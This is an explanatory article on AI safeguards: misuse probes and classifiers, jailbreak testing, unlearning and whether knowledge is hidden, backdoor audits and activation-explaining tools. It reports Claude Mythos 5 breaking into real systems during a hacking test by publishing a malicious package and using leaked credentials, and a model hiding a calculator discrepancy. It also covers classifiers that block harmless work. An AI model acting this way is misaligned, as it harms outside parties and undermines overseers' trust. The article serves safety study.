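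The software that runs a model usually processes requests from many users in one batch. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source tool for adding probes to such software, and warns that waiting for a probe's result on one request can delay all the others in the batch. A probe that runs in parallel avoids this delay, but it can only report a problem, not stop the reply. The developer also has to decide whether, when a probe takes too long, the reply should continue, which risks missing an attack, or stop, which means refusing the user because of a technical fault.

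### Why the results cannot be ranked

The three teams measured different things, so their headline numbers do not show which system is best.

| System | Misuse it looks for | Main test material | What the team counted | How the team set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini probes | Hacking | Ordinary prompts, near misses and attacks, some very long | Prompts, combined into a weighted error | Lowest weighted error on validation data |
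| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A month of real traffic, and attacks by human testers | Flagged traffic, and serious weaknesses per thousand attempts | In several comparisons, refusal of 0.1% of public chats |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Hacking | Long sessions with AI agents | Chunks and whole conversations | Flags on at most 5% of harmless validation conversations |

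For example, Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% is not directly comparable with the 5.4% of harmless conversations that Reflection's probe flagged. Anthropic measured everyday traffic, very little of which has anything to do with weapons. Reflection used long conversations from a deliberately difficult collection, and one false alarm was enough to count a whole conversation as flagged. The same probe, at the same threshold, flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's either, because one session can contain many exchanges.

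Weapons are also an easier subject for a classifier than hacking, because few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, while programmers search for security flaws every day. Ranking the systems would require running them on the same conversations with the same policy and the same limit on false alarms. That would be awkward because each probe needs the activations of its own model.

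### What happens after a flag

The most direct response to a flag is to block the reply. Anthropic's weapons classifiers can do this before the model starts writing or partway through an answer. Blocking stops harmful text quickly, but a false alarm cuts off an innocent user's answer.

Human review is slower and requires the developer to store conversations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists 30-day retention of all traffic among the conditions for using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which some businesses may find harder to accept than an occasional refusal. Reviewers can look for patterns across many conversations, and the developer can then restrict or ban an account. Banned users can return, as the operator of the covert biology platform did within days of Anthropic's ban.

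Anthropic chose a compromise for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026, by passing flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a cascade for hacking much like the one for weapons. When it flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 on most interfaces. Users always learn when this happens, according to the launch announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

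A false alarm under this system gives the user a worse answer instead of no answer, and an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 already offered. In a test of the ability to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Opus 4.8 can still help an attacker. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards.

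### The cost to legitimate users

Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without switching to Opus. Anthropic's product head conceded that the safeguards might block some harmless requests at first. The other sessions, at most 5%, come mainly from people in a few fields. CovertSwarm, a company that tests other firms' security, complains in *Claude Fable 5* that the classifiers catch far more than real misuse, and writes that "for anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." CovertSwarm has a commercial interest in looser rules, but Anthropic does not dispute its basic point.

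Anthropic blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the classifiers flag requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless material.

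An early bypass of the safeguards led to tighter restrictions. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

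Anthropic's own tests suggested that the bypass had provided little additional capability. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The dispute over silent safeguards

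At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it applied a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop leading language models. The company regards such use as a breach of its terms if the user is building a competitor. The dispute over this safeguard is relevant to any system that responds to flags, although it does not concern misuse such as attacks or weapons. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic planned to make the model less effective by changing the prompt, steering its activations or slightly altering its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

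The best argument for not telling users when a safeguard has acted is that a visible flag immediately shows attackers that an attempt has failed, so they can adjust it and try again. An attacker who gets a slightly worse answer may not know whether the safeguard was responsible. But the essay raises the question of why, if this approach works so well, Anthropic did not use it for hacking, where the danger seems greater.

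A silent safeguard also hides its mistakes from users, who are best placed to report them. User complaints about earlier classifiers had helped Anthropic improve them. AI safety researchers could not tell whether Fable 5's answers were the best it could produce, and some were reluctant to use it. The developer could also widen the safeguard's scope without outsiders noticing.

By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had replaced the silent safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model. One reader commented that the change came with many more false positives, and reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader only knew about the switch from the notice. Telling users about the switch also gives attackers more information, but this seems worthwhile when a safeguard makes mistakes, because it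 likely affects far more legitimate users than attackers.

### Verified access for security professionals

Better classifiers can reduce these false alarms but not eliminate them, because a company checking its own server and an intruder may send exactly the same request. The activations can reflect the difference only as far as the conversation reveals it. In the Gemini tests, the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of the short near misses, and Flash 14.1%.

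One answer is to find out who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, gives approved security professionals access to models that block less of their work. Users without approval can still use the general models to patch known flaws or look for weaknesses in their own source code, but the classifiers may interrupt other work, such as analysing malware or checking whether a flaw is exploitable.

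The programme has three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic works with the US government to review every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth. The company may reject organisations whose identity it cannot confirm, and it considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

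Approved members must normally let Anthropic keep their data and have people review automated flags, and Anthropic can withdraw their access. An approved account would be valuable to a thief, so even members at the Defense level must use phishing-resistant login checks by 15 December 2026. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its customers' security, as CovertSwarm does, has to apply separately for each service. The programme therefore suits large companies with their own security teams better than independent researchers or small consultancies.

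### Attackers who adapt

Probes are not secure, even if, as Anthropic argues, attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Every method they tested, including prompted language models, missed at least some of the publicly known jailbreaks.

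Because the human testers who attacked Anthropic's weapons classifiers could adapt, their low success rate is better evidence than results from replaying old attacks. The results for hacking are less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute began testing Fable 5's final safeguards shortly before the release. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute was still improving the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model.

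A public bounty programme produced better results for Anthropic. In about 100,000 attempts against very similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks, both of which were among the simpler tasks. But participants had less freedom than real attackers, because they could not automate attempts through Anthropic's API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

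Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to be perfect. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public, which it can do because Fable 5 runs on servers where Anthropic controls the safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, by contrast, can run it without the probe.

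## Removing dangerous knowledge and checking that it is gone

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out text monitors as easily as probes. Nobody else sees their conversations, so the developer cannot ban them for misuse. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already made.

Trained refusals do remain when someone downloads a model's weights, but people remove those too. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered the model so that it no longer refuses. People have downloaded some of these models millions of times, though partly for safety research.

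Any lasting protection has to be in the model's weights. If a model has no knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. A developer can try to achieve this by filtering the training data, so the model never learns the material, or by unlearning, which means training the finished model to forget it.

### How filtering and unlearning work

A developer can filter dangerous text out of the training data before training begins. A keyword search, which takes little compute, typically picks out documents that might be dangerous, and a small language model then decides which of those to drop. Training then goes ahead as usual. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, and correcting a mistake can mean training the model again.

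Unlearning needs a "forget set" of text that the model should lose and a "retain set" of text that it should still handle well. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each token there becomes less probable instead of more. If this goes on too long, it damages the model's other abilities. A gentler version, Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), uses this loss for an answer in the forget set:

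L = (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability the model now gives the answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a constant the developer chooses. With β = 1, the loss starts at about 1.39. Once the answer is a hundred times less probable than before, the loss is about 0.02, and lowering the probability further would barely reduce it.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes the activations at a chosen layer instead:

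L = ‖a(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖a(x_r) − a₀(x_r)‖²

The first term pushes the activations on forget-set text, a(x_f), towards a random direction u scaled by c. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations on retain-set text, a(x_r), close to those of the original model, a₀(x_r).

Neither loss measures whether the knowledge is still stored. Training can lower the NPO loss by making an answer improbable, and the RMU loss by scrambling the activations whenever the topic comes up. In both cases, the weights that encode the knowledge could remain almost intact.

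Some researchers have tried to find the knowledge inside a model and remove it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) breaks the vectors in a model's MLP layers into recognisable features and deletes the ones connected with a chosen concept. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this reduced accuracy on the concept to as low as 7.7%. The method was only modestly better at this than the leading alternatives, but it did much less harm to other knowledge. An earlier study from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had less success with sparse autoencoders. Changing several features at once made a model unlearn several topics, but the side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's.

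### Why a score of 25% proves little

The usual check is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024 along with RMU. Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and test knowledge closely related to dangerous knowledge. The 1,987 cybersecurity questions each have four options, so a model that guesses will get about 25% of them right. Developers hope the WMDP score will fall to about that level while scores on general tests stay the same.

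A model that has lost the knowledge will score about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. A model that always answers "A" will get the same score if the right answers are spread evenly, and so will one whose activations turn to noise whenever a question mentions malware. The test also requires the model to match its answer to a letter, a skill unrelated to hacking, and unlearning may have damaged only that skill.

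Nor would a tester see the below-chance score that can give away a sandbagging model, because scrambled activations lead only to guessing.

### Shone and Dunlap's second test

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined existing public models that had been trained with various unlearning methods to forget WMDP's cybersecurity material. They compared each model's neurons with those of the original to find out how each family of methods lowered the WMDP score and whether the facts were still there. They concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

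The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that the experiment included 23 unlearned models, some of which scored close to 25% on the ordinary test. The researchers then removed the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers.

Suppose a tester asks the model a harmless question, such as which port encrypted web traffic normally uses. In the letter test, the tester compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In the full-answer test, the tester compares the probabilities that the model would write "443" or each of the three wrong numbers. If an answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tester may have to correct for length.

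According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Guessing would rank it first about a quarter of the time. This fits Shone and Dunlap's conclusion about most methods, although 新智元 counts models, and one method can produce several.

Some right answers could be easier to spot, for example because the wrong options are badly written, so a model that had never seen the material might also score above 25%. It probably wouldn't score high enough to explain all 14 results, but testing such a model would show whether it does.

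### Two ways of hiding an answer

In some models, unlearning has the effect of adding noise to the activations as soon as the model reads text about cybersecurity. 新智元 compares this to someone scribbling on your notes while you work out a problem. Shone and Dunlap call such mechanisms "backdoor"-like, because a backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, and here the trigger is the topic. The methods that seemed most successful on the letter test worked this way, so a developer who chose a method by its WMDP score would tend to pick one of them.

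With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and TAR (a method designed to resist tampering), the right answer instead seemed to form partway through the layers, and the model then suppressed it near the output. A group of neurons that are normally active on all text fired 3 to 50 times as strongly as before, and hundreds of times as strongly with TAR. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) had already warned that methods which only suppress the target words leave internal activations that adversarial prompts can exploit.

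The researchers also intervened on the models, because seeing an answer in the middle layers doesn't prove that the model could still use it. In several models, returning only a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place.

A few dozen neurons are probably too few to contain that much knowledge. According to 新智元, removing a single fact in the companion study of ordinary facts took between 44 and 273 neurons in 15 of 18 cases. So the neurons that unlearning changed were more likely blocking the answers than storing them.

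Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

This result also makes the other nine models look less reassuring. At 32–47%, models trained with K-FADE or CUT would not have ranked the right answer first on most questions, so they would presumably have passed the full-answer test even though they retained much of their knowledge. Passing that test is better evidence of removal than a low WMDP score, but it isn't proof.

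The companion study also shows why a wrong answer can be misleading evidence that knowledge is gone. When the researchers disturbed the neurons that a model used to recall that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. It still had the information that the author was a famous Latin American writer. Similarly, a model that answers a question about an attack incorrectly may have lost one detail but kept nearly all the related knowledge.

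In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining had not taught the models these answers, so they must still have had them.

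Shone and Dunlap add an explanation of where the failure lies, which could help researchers design a better method. But they studied only cybersecurity, and only models that researchers had made public. Their comparison of neurons can also be used to find behaviour that someone has planted in a model.

### Microsoft's stress test

Someone who can only type prompts cannot reset neurons, so hidden knowledge might still be out of that person's reach. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft posted the paper in August, and Microsoft Research publicised it on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026).

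The researchers used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from the training it gets in the experiment. The researchers trained a small Llama model, with 3 billion weights, on all 4,000 questions and their answers. They then used six methods to make copies of that model forget 2, 10 or 20 authors.

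Two of the methods add something to the prompt, such as a false answer to the question, and leave the weights unchanged. This would be useless for an open-weight model, because the user could leave the addition out. Both methods also did badly on the usual measure, Forget Quality, which compares the unlearned model with one never trained on the forgotten authors. With 20 authors to forget, their scores were close to zero.

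The other four methods change the weights, and three of them scored above 0.9. The researchers asked each version that had forgotten two authors 40 questions in eight styles, including role-play, claims of authority, multiple choice and unfinished text. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third rated how much of the true answer each reply contained, from 0 to 1, and the team counted any rating above 0.2 as a recovery.

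| Method | Forget Quality (1 is best) | Recovery rate under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |

RMU had the highest recovery rate, 84.3%, but it already looked the weakest of the four on ordinary questions. SimNPO's result is more informative because its Forget Quality was nearly perfect, yet its recovery rate was only about 13 points below that of a model that had unlearned nothing.

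The two measures conflict less than they appear to. TOFU calculates Forget Quality as the p-value of a statistical test on the probabilities that the two models give to right and wrong answers. A score of 0.999 means the test detected no difference, which is weak evidence that the models match when there are only 40 questions to compare. The test also uses probabilities, so it doesn't measure what the model writes in answer to a question.

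The amount recovered depended heavily on the style of question. Multiple-choice questions recovered the least, between 45% and 70% depending on the unlearning method, while prompts that claimed authority or posed as system instructions recovered between 82.5% and 90%. If the same pattern holds for dangerous knowledge as for these biographies, multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are among the least likely to expose what a model has kept. Questions that exposed retained knowledge in one unlearned model also often failed to do so in another, so a developer cannot rely on a list of prompts that worked on a different unlearning method.

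The recovery rates are probably too high. A person checked ten replies without knowing the judge's scores and found that the judge had counted two plausible but false answers as recoveries and missed one true answer. The researchers' main example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name. Gupta and colleagues compare their rates with those of the model before unlearning, but not with those of a model that was never trained on facts about the two authors, so nobody can tell how many of the "recovered" answers were lucky guesses.

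I still think the main finding holds, though I trust the exact percentages less. Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores agreed closely with a simple measure of shared wording (a correlation of 0.924), and guesses would rarely reproduce the wording of an answer about an invented person.

Asking the same questions in seven other languages, without adversarial wording, recovered only 33 answers in 1,116 attempts, or about 3%. In this test, the team counted an answer as recovered only if its wording overlapped with the reference answer, which might miss correct answers phrased differently. So the low figure is not strong evidence that translation is harmless.

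Invented biographies are also an imperfect stand-in for knowledge about weapons or hacking. The model learned them in one short round of training, while a commercial model learns real technical knowledge from many documents and alongside related subjects. That probably makes real knowledge harder to remove.

Newer methods may do better. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method and one rival, PDU, reduced the probability of answers the model was meant to forget to 0.01 or less on the same benchmark while keeping the model useful. It also tested the model with reworded and altered questions, and ran small retraining tests, each only once. NPO also makes such answers improbable, so a low probability alone does not show that *BLADE*'s method removes them.

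Sondej and Yang, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, say that current techniques consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge, partly because they aren't selective enough. Much of what a model computes when processing text about a virus is general, such as grammar or basic biology. Their method identifies these common patterns and excludes them before calculating how to change the weights, so that training acts only on what is specific to the facts being removed. They tested it on WMDP facts in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and judged it by accuracy after an attack, which is the right measure.

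### The evidence for filtering

Filtering has so far been harder to undo than unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text on biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then trained these models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times better than existing methods applied after training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

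We would expect this if the knowledge is really absent. An attacker who retrains a filtered model has to find material on the subject and teach it to the model, whereas retraining an unlearned model may only require undoing a block.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it has to be done before training. A developer with a finished model would have to repeat the whole training run, whereas unlearning takes a small fraction of that computing power. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, because the same papers may help both a vaccine developer and someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. A model with 6.9 billion weights is also small by current standards, and a much larger one might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter left in.

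The best-established weakness of filtering is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied at run time. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use such information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool. A user could also paste in a virology manual that had been removed from the training data, and a model that reads well could explain it. Unlearning would have the same weakness even if it really removed the facts.

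Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for or cannot obtain it. It protects much less where good documentation is easy to find, as it often is in computer security. Filtering also works poorly for hacking because attackers rely heavily on ordinary knowledge of programming and networks, which no developer would want to leave out of the training data.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an attempt to combine the advantages of the two approaches by training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a limited part of its weights, which the developer can then remove. The developer could in principle keep a complete version for approved biologists and publish the one without that part. As with unlearning, the developer would have to check whether the knowledge had stayed in that part of the weights.

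### Judging a claim of removal

A developer that claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model should be able to provide the following:

1. **A description of the attacker.** Blocking an answer may be enough against people who can only send prompts to a company's servers. For an open-weight model, the claim has to hold against people who can change the weights.
2. **A comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.** A filtered model of the same size is ideal. It shows how many answers a model can get right by guessing, and so how low a score removal should produce.
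3. **Results from several kinds of question.** These should include the probabilities of full answers and replies in the model's own words, as well as multiple choice.
4. **Results from prompts written against this particular model.** The testers should revise the prompts that fail, and people should check a sample of the automated judge's decisions, ideally many more than ten.
5. **A search inside the model.** If the right answer appears in the middle layers, or comes back after a very small change, the model is hiding it. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, since the testers may have looked in the wrong place.
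6. **A retraining test on separate facts.** The testers should retrain the model on part of the removed material and ask only about the rest, as Deeb and Roger did. Fast recovery means that the knowledge was still there. The developer should also state how much retraining the testers tried.
7. **Results with the information supplied.** The testers should give the model relevant documents or a search tool, because many users will have both.
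8. **A check for damage in written answers.** Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm that steering does to a model's writing, and unlearning could easily cause similar harm. The questions should cover neighbouring subjects, such as ordinary virology, where damage is most likely.

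## Finding planted behaviour and explaining harmful actions

Some of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap studied had acquired something like a backdoor by accident. People can also plant one on purpose. For example, someone could alter an open-weight model so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company, then upload it again under a harmless name. Anyone who checks that model has to look for a behaviour without knowing what it is or what triggers it. When a model has already done something harmful, investigators know what it did but have to work out why.

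### An auditing game with a known answer

Researchers practise finding hidden flaws in auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and others look for it. The first team knows the answer, so it can tell which methods worked. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model with a hidden objective. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also began exploiting errors that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

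Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

An auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to trace an odd answer to its source in the training data. For example, an auditor who finds chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong can check which features are active at that point, then look for training documents that activate the same features. But the teams that could do this could also search the documents directly, so the game does not show what they could have found with interpretability alone. It also tested only one flaw, and the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' later sandbagging game did much worse.

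Outside auditors rarely see a developer's training data, so a method that works without it would help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had AI agents investigate the model from the 2025 game. Agents with a new tool that describes activations in sentences were better at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour than agents without it, and they could succeed without the training data. However, the test may have favoured the tool, because the model had learned its objective from documents that described it, and such an objective is probably easier to put into words than a habit learned from rewards alone.

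### Comparing a model with its original

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the alteration can compare the two versions. Shone and Dunlap did this by looking for neurons whose activity had changed after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). In several of the models trained to unlearn information, a few dozen neurons were blocking some of the answers, few enough for a person to go through. If someone had planted a backdoor, the texts that make the changed neurons fire might reveal the trigger.

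The comparison has two obvious limits. Ordinary fine-tuning, for instance on medical questions, also changes neurons, so the auditor has to separate those changes from the planted one. The test texts also have to include the trigger or something close to it, because a neuron that responds only to the trigger may behave the same in both models on all other text. Comparing the weights would show that something had changed, but not how the change affects the model's behaviour.

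*Lazare, veni foras*, published by Microsoft Research in November 2026, describes an attack that plants a backdoor in an AI agent by reprogramming normally dormant neurons. If those neurons stay dormant on ordinary text, a comparison using only such text would miss them.

A tool that scanned public models for backdoors would have the same problem as a misuse probe. If altered models are rare, most of the models it flags will be clean unless false alarms are even rarer, so a flag alone would be a poor reason to accuse whoever uploaded the model. A company would learn much more from a flag on a model it already suspected.

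Steering might switch off a backdoor that an auditor suspects but cannot locate. The auditor would have to compare any apparent success with steering in random directions, because disturbing the model in any direction may interrupt a backdoor. A direction taken from a probe that is not specific to one backdoor might work no better than a random one, because the probe could be detecting a by-product of bad behaviour, such as a general representation of harmful text, rather than the mechanism that responds to the trigger.

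### Turning activations into sentences

The tool that helped the auditing agents is called a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Anthropic published the method in May 2026. An ordinary sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features that someone then has to label, whereas an NLA writes a few short paragraphs about them. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take the model's activations at a single token, from one layer about two-thirds of the way through.
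2. A copy of the model, called the activation verbalizer, receives this list of numbers in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description.
3. A second copy, which has only the layers up to that point, reads the description but never sees the original numbers. This is the activation reconstructor, and it tries to rebuild the list.
4. The training program measures the difference between the rebuilt list and the original. It rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the errors smaller still.

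If h is the original list, V(h) the description and R(V(h)) the rebuilt list, then training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average L divided by the average error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 0 means the description was no better than that guess, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Their finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20 to 40% of the variance in the activations could not be recovered from the descriptions.

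The method did not work with two plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer had never received activations in that form and wrote nonsense. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries. They cut off texts at random points, took the activations at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what came before. This training alone raised the score to about 0.3 or 0.4.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, for example by using the order of the paragraphs to carry information that no reader would notice. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

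Karvonen and colleagues describe a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator can ask the oracle about a particular suspicion instead of waiting for a description to mention it. But training an oracle requires questions with known answers, such as what the model's instructions said. There are no known answers about whether a model privately doubts what it is writing, so an oracle has to generalise from easier questions to answer that one. An NLA doesn't need known answers because it uses reconstruction as its test.

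### How to catch a fluent but false explanation

NLA descriptions can include made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description said that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not mention the annals, but they exist and fit the subject, so a reader who saw only the description would have no reason to doubt it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same as training went on.

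They had another model extract each claim about the input text and check it against the text. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results varied too much to show whether any single claim was true.

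These checks work because anyone can look up what the text says. Investigators usually want to know what the model was doing with the text, which can't be looked up, so the researchers sought independent evidence in each case they examined.

In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the calculator's result. A separate method that traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

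In a second case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian, well before the model had written any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

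Investigators can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, it produced the intended change about half the time. So the description had captured something the model was using, though not the whole plan.

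### Claude's attacks on real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic used NLAs to investigate much more serious behaviour. Four Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. No one had asked them to attack outsiders, so this was misalignment, not misuse.

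In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It had spent much of the session trying to get an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems, all apparently security companies' scanners, installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

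Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that it was inside a simulation. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic largely accepted this account and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

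Experiments with the transcripts were much of the reason for the change. The investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system but did not do so while pursuing its plan.

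The investigators also replayed the incident from chosen points with altered evidence. When they added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 settled on the PyPI plan, it noted that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When one line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

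Timing also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if the model had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum helped bias how the model interpreted new evidence.

### What the activations added

In the replays, evidence that the target was real had little effect on Mythos 5's actions. The replays cannot show whether the model represented that evidence internally while writing that the target was not real, so the investigators examined its activations. They used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how similar an activation is to the average activation just before a given word.

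Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The text contained no such hedging. The NLA gave a more direct signal. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, the NLA indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real Stripe checkout page.

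Anthropic calls this evidence weakly suggestive, which seems about right. The difference in the T-lens scores is small. "Real" can also mean several things in an NLA description, and a real checkout page might just be one that loaded and worked. It would help to know how often the same signal appears in exercises that actually are simulated. If that rate were also about 19%, the result would be little evidence of hidden doubts.

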